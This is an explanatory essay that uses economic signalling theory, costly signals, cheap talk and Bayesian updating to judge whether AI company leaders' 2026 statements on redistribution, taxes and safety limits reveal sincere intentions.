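# Reading AI industry leaders' statements on redistribution and safety as costly or cheap signals

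## What have AI leaders said about risk and income, and why is it hard to interpret?

The heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies regularly warn the public that their products may take over a large share of paid work, and several say that AI could become dangerous. They have asked governments to support people's incomes and regulate AI, and in 2026 some of them asked for agreed limits on the technology itself. Meanwhile, their companies earn money by selling automation and compete to release the strongest model. Economists have long studied how much an outsider can learn about a leader's intentions from such statements, a problem they call signalling. The AI industry has now made enough promises to provide some evidence on this question.

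On 1 June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, announced that it had filed confidentially with the US securities regulator to sell shares to the public for the first time. It had just raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026). By 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on what governments should do as AI advances. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. This could be a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and the money could come from "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". Anthropic is presumably one of the relevant companies, and the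 people about to buy its shares would owe the capital gains tax.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, published a statement about safety. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. They asked rival companies to agree on limits that no one would pass without first proving that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

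Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), which it called "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's own safety assessment rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same text that proposes the limits.

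Neither case is enough to show hypocrisy. A tax on every AI company would not obviously weaken Anthropic against its rivals, so Amodei can want both the tax and the share sale. Altman and Brockman wrote about superintelligence, which they do not claim to have built, and they argued for shared rules because a cautious company acting alone would fall behind. The statements are still hard to interpret, because a leader who meant none of this could have published the same words in the same month and also filed for the share sale or released the model.

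### The companies and the people who speak for them

Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and in March 2026 was heading for a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI also has a non-profit foundation with its own money to spend.

Amodei and other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. He owned roughly 2 per cent of it in August 2026, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026), a stake worth about $19 billion at the June valuation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to appoint a majority of the directors, and the company planned to give its founders extra votes as protection against outside shareholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Associated Press reported that it went public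 on 19 November 2026.

Elon Musk heads SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The merger raised SpaceX's valuation to $1.25 trillion, and SpaceX too has since sold shares to the public. Demis Hassabis's position differs from that of the other three because he runs Google DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google, and Google decides what happens to the profits. His main proposal of 2026 was about safety. He called for a US-led body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it alongside comparable proposals from the other three companies.

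These arrangements matter because a leader can be sincere and still be unable to do what they say. Hassabis would need Google's consent to slow down a product. Amodei answers to a board, and a trust picks most of its directors. An outsider therefore has to judge both a speaker's intentions and their power to act on them, but the public statements are mainly about intentions.

### Forecasts, advice, promises and acts

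Much confusion about these leaders comes from treating everything they say as the same kind of statement. Amodei's essay alone contains a forecast (a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss), advice to governments (tax AI companies, and give regulators the power to block unsafe models), and promises about Anthropic's own conduct, such as paying for any rise in electricity prices that its data centres cause. He describes the legislative proposal and the policy framework that Anthropic released with the essay as "first steps to signal our seriousness". To judge whether they do signal seriousness, a reader has to consider the forecast, the advice and the promises separately, because different evidence would count for or against each.

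Forecasts can be checked once their dates pass. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. He also predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and do assembly-line work within ten. The five years ended in March 2026, by which time people were using chatbots for both legal documents and medical advice. The assembly-line forecast has until 2031. Musk has said that work will become optional in less than 20 years and perhaps in as few as 10, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). A good record makes a forecaster worth listening to about the pace of AI, but it is no evidence of whether he would share the proceeds. Someone with no wish to share them could make the same prediction, and might make it gladly, because saying that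 a product will replace most workers also helps to sell it.

Policy advice can be confused with a forecast. Altman's 2021 essay followed its forecast with a recommendation to tax companies and land. In June 2026 Musk called for direct payments from the US Treasury to Americans, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*. By late September he was at the White House describing a "universal high income" as something that AI and robots would most likely bring, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. Summarizing both statements as "Musk supports income payments" hides the fact that he asked the government to act in June but only made a prediction at the White House.

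The useful test of an AI leader's advice is whether the company spends money for or against the bill once a government is in a position to act on it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended "substantial financial backing" for its two proposals. The passage gives no figure, but outsiders can look for the spending when it comes. It also helps to ask who would pay. Under Musk's plan the Treasury would, whereas Amodei's taxes would fall partly on his own company. A third check is whether the advice is consistent with the leader's earlier conduct. *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) contrasts Musk's drive to cut federal spending with his call for federal cheques. Such inconsistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because people do change their minds and can change their advice without penalty. Altman, a long-standing supporter of basic income, said in May 2026 that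 fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that citizens should hold a stake in AI instead. He may well have good reasons, but nothing he had said before exposed him to a penalty for switching.

A promise, or commitment, concerns the speaker's own future conduct. When judging one, it helps to ask whether it is specific enough for someone to catch a breach and whether the speaker has yet had occasion to break it. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and would relax constraints as evidence came in. It is hard to imagine a decision that clearly violates this. He also promised that the company would be open about when, how and why its principles change, and an unannounced change would break that promise. Anthropic's electricity pledge can also be checked, at least in principle, from utility bills.

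The November statement by Altman and Brockman is harder to classify. They call their preference for never building superintelligence a commitment, but it would constrain them only if OpenAI found that it could build superintelligence and could not control it. Until then, nobody can see them break the commitment or sacrifice anything to keep it.

An irrevocable act is something the leader cannot take back, like transferring shares. Readers most often go wrong in judging whether the act has happened. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), a Persian-language account. President Trump confirmed the talks but did not announce an agreement. The offer is a kind of promise, which OpenAI can withdraw until it transfers the shares. OpenAI's pause in training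 and testing its most capable models in September 2026 comes closer to an irrevocable act, because the company can resume training but cannot recover the lost time. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is the company's own estimate.

The next, less obvious question is whether a leader with quite different motives would have said or done the same. Economists have terms for discussing this.

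### Why a sincere leader and an opportunist sound alike

A signal is a statement or act from which others infer something they cannot observe, such as a leader's intentions. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds no one and cannot be directly checked. A costly signal is one that burdens a sincere sender less than an insincere one.

A costly signal is one that costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one, so spending a large sum does not necessarily make a signal costly in this sense. OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. That is about 0.03 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and a leader who cared only about calming the public might consider it money well spent. A better example would be a contract that obliged a company to stop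 training at a measured level of ability, with an outside checker and a heavy fine. Signing it would cost little to a leader who meant to stop there anyway and a great deal to one who did not.

Most of the statements above are closer to cheap talk, so a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the speaker is sincere. The statements may still be true. Amodei may mean everything he has said about taxing AI companies, and Altman may mean what he has said about superintelligence.

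Self-interest is not a reliable test of sincerity either, because a policy that serves a leader's interests is often one he could also support on principle. In a January 2026 essay Amodei offered billionaires what he called "a pragmatic argument" for higher taxes on AI wealth, which was that if they did not support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Someone who cared about inequality could make that argument to persuade people who do not, but so could someone worried mainly about his own fortune. Amodei was open about the selfish reason, which is perhaps to his credit, but a reader still cannot tell which reason moves him, or whether both do. The motive for offering a 5 per cent stake is similarly hard to judge, since the Financial Times reported that the offer was partly meant to ease political pressure on OpenAI in Washington.

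The companies' actions are a limited guide to their leaders' motives. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards for AI and named building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI planned to work with this system on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. A leader who believes that people cannot solve alignment unaided would want such a system for safety, and a leader who wants to beat Anthropic and Google would want it because it would speed up everything else. The goal fits both motives, so it should hardly change an observer's opinion of Altman. Conduct that only one of these leaders would choose would be better evidence, but the public record so far offers few clear examples.

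### Who needs to know

Legislators already use these statements. When Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres in 2026, she cited Silicon Valley's warnings that AI would displace workers into a "permanent underclass". She needed only the forecast for her argument, so it hardly mattered whether the forecasters were sincere.

Leaders' sincerity matters much more when a legislature decides how strict a law has to be. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require the leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need further tools to change what companies do, including a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. A law that only exposes faults is enough if the leaders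 would fix them anyway, but otherwise it needs penalties. Congress has to decide whether to include penalties before it knows what the leaders would do.

Voters also have to decide whether to trust AI leaders about money. Unions in California said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures to put a one-time 5 per cent billionaire wealth tax on the November 2026 ballot. A voter who trusts AI's new billionaires to share the gains has less reason to support such a tax.

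Staff decide whether to stay, and some work on dangerous systems partly because they trust their employer to stop in time. They also see things outsiders do not, such as how much computing power a safety team actually gets.

Investors reading the same sentences hope for the opposite. If Altman and Brockman mean what they wrote, OpenAI will stop building more powerful products past some point, however profitable those might be. That would reassure a legislator, but anyone considering OpenAI's shares would have to count it as a limit on what they could earn. Wiredesk reports that the company now plans to list its shares in 2027.

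## When does a statement reveal what the speaker will do?

A legislator deciding how far to trust the head of an AI company is in much the same position as an employer hiring a stranger. The employer cannot find out before hiring how productive an applicant will be, and knows that every applicant has reason to boast. The economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out in *Job Market Signaling* when the employer can still learn something from what applicants do. Later work on signalling, including the work on AI companies, builds on his model.

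### Why expense alone proves nothing

The model has two groups of workers. Each worker is worth 1 to an employer in the less productive group and 2 in the more productive group. Anyone can get education, but it doesn't make them more productive. An amount of education y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

Suppose employers believe that people with at least a threshold amount of education, y*, are productive, and pay them 2 and everyone else 1. Everyone then gets either y* or no education, since any other amount adds cost without raising pay. A less productive worker nets 1 without studying and 2 − y* by reaching the threshold, and so does not study if y* is above 1. A more productive worker, for whom education costs half as much, nets 1 or 2 − y*/2, and so studies if y* is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2,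 only the more productive workers get the degree, so the employers' belief is correct. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the types behave differently and the receiver, here the employer, can tell them apart.

If education cost both groups the same, it would be worth buying for everyone or for no one, and raising the price would not help tell them apart. The cost of a signal therefore has to differ between types. When an AI company does something expensive, an observer should ask whether a less sincere company would have found it just as affordable.

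A signal must cost some senders more than others to be informative, but that difference is not sufficient. If half the workers are more productive, employers may pay graduates the average, 1.5, and assume that anyone without a degree is less productive. With a threshold of 0.4, even a less productive worker does better by studying, earning 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 after the cost of study instead of 1 without a degree. Everyone gets the degree, so employers learn nothing from it. This is called pooling. It could also happen with safety frameworks, the rules AI companies publish for testing their strongest models and responding if the models prove dangerous. If outsiders come to expect a framework from every company, a careless company will publish one to avoid standing out.

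Spence added that if education were very productive in itself, everyone would invest heavily in it and it could stop working as a signal. Safety testing that also finds the bugs customers complain about has this problem, since a company indifferent to safety would pay for it too. He also described signalling costs as a substitute for reputation. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but more prominent senders can. AI leaders address the same legislators and journalists year after year, so they may have a reputation to lose even when a statement has no other cost.

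### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is sometimes informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know, and whose interests partly coincide with the receiver's. It shows that the sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the report can be more precise when their interests are closer.

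An example with invented numbers shows why. A company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator considers every level equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the danger, while the company wants them 0.1 laxer. The company cannot credibly report an exact figure, because it would be tempted to understate it, but it can credibly say "low" or "high". If "low" means anything from 0 to 0.7, the regulator sets the rules at the middle of that range, 0.35. If "high" means 0.7 to 1, it sets them at 0.85. A company whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like rules of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so either word suits it equally well. Companies with safer models prefer to say "low" and companies with more dangerous ones prefer to say "high", so the regulator can believe either word. If the company wanted the rules to be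 laxer by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

The direction of the gap also matters. If the company wanted rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator did, "high" would cover everything from 0.3 to 1. A company might want stricter rules because they burden smaller rivals, which would be a form of regulatory capture (regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms). A warning of high danger is therefore more informative from a company that prefers laxer rules than the regulator does.

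Cheap talk is less able to show whether a speaker is sincere. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that costless messages reveal nothing when every type of sender wants the same response. For example, all job applicants want the higher wage, so all say they are productive. Similarly, leaders want the public to trust them whether or not they would keep their promises. A leader's warning about unemployment may therefore carry some information about AI, but the same leader's assurance that the company will behave well carries much less.

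Verifiable evidence works differently. Sobel describes models in which senders may stay silent but cannot lie. For example, a good pianist can prove her skill by playing. The best senders have reason to show their evidence, the next best then show theirs to avoid being taken for worse, and so on, until observers treat silence as bad news. If some AI companies published audited figures on how much computing power their safety teams receive, an observer could draw conclusions about the companies that did not. But this depends on outsiders being able to check the figures and agreeing on which are better.

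### Four ways to pay for a promise

Political scientists took up signalling because governments also need others to believe them. According to Reiter (2025) in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state could make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they back down, such as anger among voters at home, whereas they sink costs by paying for something upfront, such as mobilizing troops.

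In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon acknowledged that this is puzzling, because leaders do bluff in real crises. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying hands, but this creates a greater risk of war because a leader with tied hands finds it hard to retreat. A company faces a milder version of this risk if it binds itself to a safety rule that later turns out to be mistaken.

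Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, shown here with hypothetical examples from an AI company.

| | The sender pays in any case | The amount depends on whether the sender keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
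| Paid now | Sunk cost: the company makes a large gift to an outside safety institute | Reducible cost: the company hands over a deposit and gets it back if it keeps the promise |
| Paid later | Installment cost: the company owes an outside tester a fee every year | Tying hands: the company owes a fine if it breaks the promise |

Real signals often combine these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime but offset some of that expense in war by keeping civilians safer. Building them therefore makes a government's threat to fight more believable.

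### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company is considering a public pledge to stop training its models if they reach a certain level of danger. Being believed is worth 20 to the company, and it loses 40 if it breaks the pledge. A sincere company will want to break the pledge 5 per cent of the time, and an insincere one 60 per cent of the time. A company that wants to break the pledge does so.

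The expected cost of pledging is 0.05 × 40 = 2 for the sincere company, for a net gain of 18. For the insincere company, it is 0.6 × 40 = 24, more than the 20 it would gain. Only the sincere company pledges, so an observer who sees the pledge knows the company is sincere.

If the penalty is only 20, the expected costs fall to 1 and 12. Both companies gain by pledging, so the observer learns nothing from the pledge, although its wording has not changed. The penalty has to be above about 33 to deter the insincere company and below 400, or even the sincere company would refuse to sign. Refusing an extremely harsh pledge is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

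Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, a penalty of 40 deters no better than a penalty of 20 that is always imposed, so both companies pledge. A promise so vague that no one could prove a breach carries no effective penalty, apart from any discomfort the leader feels.

Under these assumptions, a sunk cost doesn't separate sincere companies from insincere ones. Suppose the company must pay 15 up front instead of risking a penalty. Being trusted is worth 20 to both types, so both pay. If the price is 25, neither does. Economists call a payment that costs every type the same "burned money" (Kartik, *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*). It can separate the types only if they differ in how much they gain from being believed, and the insincere company may gain more. If trust is worth 30 to the insincere company because it plans to exploit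 that trust, only the insincere company will pay 25.

### From a signal to a probability

Signals in the real world rarely separate the types completely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, covers the cases in between:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the observer believed about the sender's sincerity before the statement or act, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the statement or act is from a sincere sender than from an insincere one.

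An observer might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a leader is sincere, which means odds of 30 to 70. The leader then gives a speech calling for careful AI development. If 90 per cent of sincere leaders and 80 per cent of insincere ones would give that speech, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and the observer's estimate rises to 32.5 per cent. If the leader instead does something that 50 per cent of sincere leaders and only 5 per cent of insincere ones would do, the ratio is 10 and the estimate rises to about 81 per cent.

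Suppose 30 of 100 such leaders are sincere. If 27 sincere leaders and 56 insincere ones give the speech, most of the people giving it are insincere. But if only three or four insincere leaders perform the act, along with 15 sincere ones, a leader who performs it is probably sincere.

The rule also applies when the leader does not take the costly step. The estimate then falls from 30 to about 18 per cent, rather than to zero, because half of the sincere leaders would not have taken the step either. Staying silent when almost everyone gives the speech lowers the estimate by about as much. A leader's refusal to say what nearly all leaders say can therefore be quite good evidence of insincerity, even though saying it is poor evidence of sincerity.

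Ten speeches should move the observer little further than one did, because a leader who found it useful to give the first will probably find it useful to give the other nine. Multiplying by 1.125 for each speech would take the observer to 58 per cent, but only by treating the speeches as independent evidence.

These likelihoods are hard to estimate in practice because nobody has a sample of AI leaders whose sincerity is known. The rule is still useful because it makes observers ask how likely an insincere leader would have been to do the same thing, a question people easily forget when they like a statement.

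### Whether people read signals this way

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. He then randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and a size of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were as follows.

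| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high penalties made the threat more believable, as the theory predicts. Low ones did not, and the ratings dipped slightly, though the drop was small enough to be chance. One explanation, which Quek traces to Fearon, is that a weak signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. The difference between no installment cost and a high one was also small enough to be chance. Only reducible costs raised the ratings with each increase, perhaps because people find it natural that someone would act to get their money back.

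The first column shows how much the wording mattered, because the four signals are economically identical when the cost is zero, yet their ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45. Participants who read that X would pay "a cost of 0" for breaking its word were more trusting than those who read that X would get back a value of 0. Comparing different kinds of cost is therefore risky, but comparisons within a row are sound.

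An earlier study by Quek is less encouraging for the theory. In games played for real money, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers gave way just as often whether or not the sender had done so. Other survey experiments have found that sinking costs and tying hands do make threats more believable, so the evidence is mixed. All of it concerns threats between countries or players in a game, while AI companies mostly make reassuring promises to people who already have opinions about them.

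Those opinions affect how people read a signal. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) criticized the standard models for treating costliness as a property of the signal, when it depends partly on the person receiving it. They found that people tend to accept information that fits their general beliefs and dismiss information that does not.

Under Bayes' rule, people who start with different beliefs can legitimately disagree after seeing the same evidence. After an act with a likelihood ratio of 10, someone who began at 5 per cent should end at about 34 per cent, and someone who began at 70 per cent should end at about 96. Kertzer and colleagues found that people also judge the evidence itself differently. If the sceptic decides the act was mostly publicity and gives it a ratio of 2, they end at less than 10 per cent and can still believe they weighed the evidence fairly.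 A simple precaution is to decide what an act would prove before learning which company performed it.

### Applying the theory to AI companies

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The report's case studies cover military AI, governments' promises to develop AI in line with democratic values, and companies' decisions about releasing large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

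The report counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It treats continuing verification of AI systems and tracking of the chips in data centres as installment costs, along with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a similar product. Research into models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost, because the investment can pay off later.

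CSET's definition is looser than Spence's. It describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. This fits tying hands well, but not sunk costs, which the sender pays either way. The definition also doesn't require the price to be higher for an insincere sender. By this definition, an observer could count a company's public promise to test its models as a costly signal because breaking it would cause some embarrassment. In the toy example, embarrassment worth 20 was too little for an observer to tell the companies apart.

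The categories are still a good way to start examining a particular promise. For a pledge to test models, an observer can ask what the company has already spent, what it still has to spend, what it could get back, and who would penalize it for breaking the pledge. Often the company has committed very little and nobody in particular would penalize it. The framework doesn't include a comparison with an insincere company, so the observer has to add it.

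### When the cost is unclear or the reward comes later

Outsiders seldom know what an act cost. A company that delays a product loses some months of sales, but it may use the time to fix faults and may later win cautious customers, so an apparent sacrifice can turn out to be a good investment. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are not intentional. On this view, observers using this approach can find sacrifices wherever they want to.

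A signal can be informative even when the sender is rewarded for it, because signalling works only if sincere senders gain from it. Spence's graduates earn back the cost of their degrees, and the sincere company in the toy example comes out 18 ahead. A reward spoils the signal if an insincere company could collect it just as easily. If customers pay more for a model that has a safety certificate, and a careless company can get the certificate too, then the certificate is poor evidence of safety, however much it cost. A reward that arrives only after years of keeping the promise is harder for a careless company to collect.

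Uncertainty about the cost weakens the evidence, but the evidence still has value. In the calculation above, an act that 5 per cent of insincere leaders would perform raised the observer's estimate from 30 to 81 per cent. If the observer suspects that the act has hidden benefits and thinks 25 per cent of insincere leaders would perform it, the estimate rises only to 46 per cent, which is still a much larger change than the speech produced.

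Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they raise two problems that are harder to answer. The first is that the gain from being trusted may exceed any penalty. An aggressive state would gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one, so it would willingly accept the same sunk costs and wait. The same could happen with a company. Suppose regulators leave the insincere company in the toy example alone because of its pledge, and breaking the pledge later earns it 100. Being believed is now worth 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80 to that company, and the penalty would have to exceed 133 to stop it from pledging.

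Legal devices can raise the penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the promise is kept. They consider such reducible costs among the more promising options, but doubt that even a large sum would be enough if breaking the promise brought enormous gains. Most company promises involve much smaller gains, so this problem is most serious for promises about the most powerful systems, such as Altman and Brockman's statement on superintelligence.

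A sender's type can also change, although it is usually fixed in signalling models. Governments change hands, companies replace their chief executives, and people who gain power may come to want different things. A leader who would have kept a promise in 2026 might not keep it after several years of rapid growth. A one-time gift is evidence only about the people who made it. An annual payment that the company could stop gives observers new evidence each year, although an insincere company with enough to gain would keep paying it.

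## What do AI leaders gain or lose by making these statements?

An observer can learn little from a leader's warning if an insincere leader would gain as much by giving it, so AI leaders' incentives matter. Commentators have proposed at least five motives for the way AI leaders talk. One leader may have several, but the motives imply different behaviour in some situations, so an observer can test them.

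### Sincere belief

The simplest explanation is that the leaders believe what they say. The best evidence is that some of them said it before they had an AI product to sell. In 2015 Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. OpenAI did not yet exist, according to the introduction to *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, a repost on the forum LessWrong.

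Musk had also acted on the worry by then. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that planned to pass the money on to researchers. Two other institutes in the review each had budgets of about $1 million a year, so the gift was large for the field, though small for Musk. In 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing accidents in AI systems.

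None of the three had an AI company to advertise or protect from rivals at the time, so most of the selfish explanations fit these early statements poorly. But someone can believe early on that AI is dangerous and still plan to profit from it. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June 2015 Altman told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". He had recently invested in a company that did AI safety research.

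If a leader sincerely believes AI is dangerous, their estimate of the danger should follow the evidence and be the same for every audience. There would be reason to doubt a leader who softened the warnings whenever officials disliked them, or who privately told investors that the danger was negligible. Amodei has passed a mild version of this test. He published a long essay about AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), even though he observed in it that AI's opportunities, not its risks, had come to drive political decisions in 2025 and 2026. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz fairly called the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. Quartz, also fairly, described the same warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

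### Regulatory capture

A company may want strict rules because they hurt its rivals more than they hurt it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, is the standard account of how this works. After taking a government job reviewing proposed regulations in 1976, Yandle was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

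Yandle's explanation uses the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. Regulators were content because a simple closing law is easy to administer. He thought such alliances did best where the public had a real problem to worry about, as it did with alcohol.

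The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in 2023, describing chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. He also has an interest in the argument, because his firm invests in start-ups that such regulation might burden. For example, if a law required $20 million of safety testing, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

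Some rules affect open models, whose files anyone can download, differently. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving governments authority to block or recall dangerous AI systems. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply with a recall by switching the model off, but nobody can recall files that thousands of strangers have already copied. A recall law would therefore favour Anthropic over the publishers of open models. Someone worried about misuse of a dangerous model would want the same law, so the proposal is consistent with both safety concerns and commercial self-interest.

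In Yandle's story, the bootleggers and the Baptists are different people, but an AI leader can be both at once. Bootleggers' support for a law is also not a reason to oppose it, since the law may still do what the Baptists hope.

If leaders' main motive is regulatory capture, they would probably favour rules that mostly burden small or open rivals and resist rules aimed at the largest companies. If a company campaigned hard for a law that bound it but exempted small developers, that would be evidence against capture. Observers can look for such cases in lobbying records. Until they have, the possibility of capture is a reason to give a company's warnings less weight.

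### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a technology's sales pitch as a warning. He aimed it mainly at critics. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who denounce technology's harms would rather study the latest hyped invention than things already hurting people. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces an interview with Vinsel, extends the idea to people who are "selling something".

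Warnings about AI can work as advertising because a claim of great danger implies great power. A chief executive who warns that AI could replace half of a company's junior staff also tells employers how much they could save on wages. Vinsel argued in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that technology bubbles depend on stories that overestimate what a new system can do. But an accurate warning about a powerful product can sell it just as well.

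Critics also argue that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it diverts attention from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

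People who read about AI catastrophes rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms, such as bias and job losses, did not consistently fall. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger third experiment found no drop. In every group, people thought the present harms were more likely than the catastrophic ones.

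These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about present harms. They are weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and might still spend it on extinction risk. The experiments also did not test the leaders' own statements. The results give the advertising explanation only partial support, because the headlines made AI seem more powerful only in its ability to do damage, and Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether anyone wanted to buy it.

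If AI leaders' warnings were advertising, they would dwell on dangers that make the product look impressive and say little about faults that make it look shoddy, such as invented facts or leaked customer data. A company that regularly publicised its own embarrassing faults would therefore be evidence against this explanation. The American public has not noticed much publicity of this kind. In *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a survey for the polling firm Morning Consult, 13 per cent agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks, and 33 per cent agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns.

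### Insurance against something worse

Leaders who talk about sharing AI's gains may hope to keep more of those gains by doing so. Amodei made this selfish case openly in January, when he told billionaires that a mob would design the tax if they did not. Fortune (2026) reported that he suggested a progressive tax, either general or aimed at the large profits he expected AI companies to make. Anthropic was losing money at the time and had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028, so a tax on profits would have cost it nothing at first.

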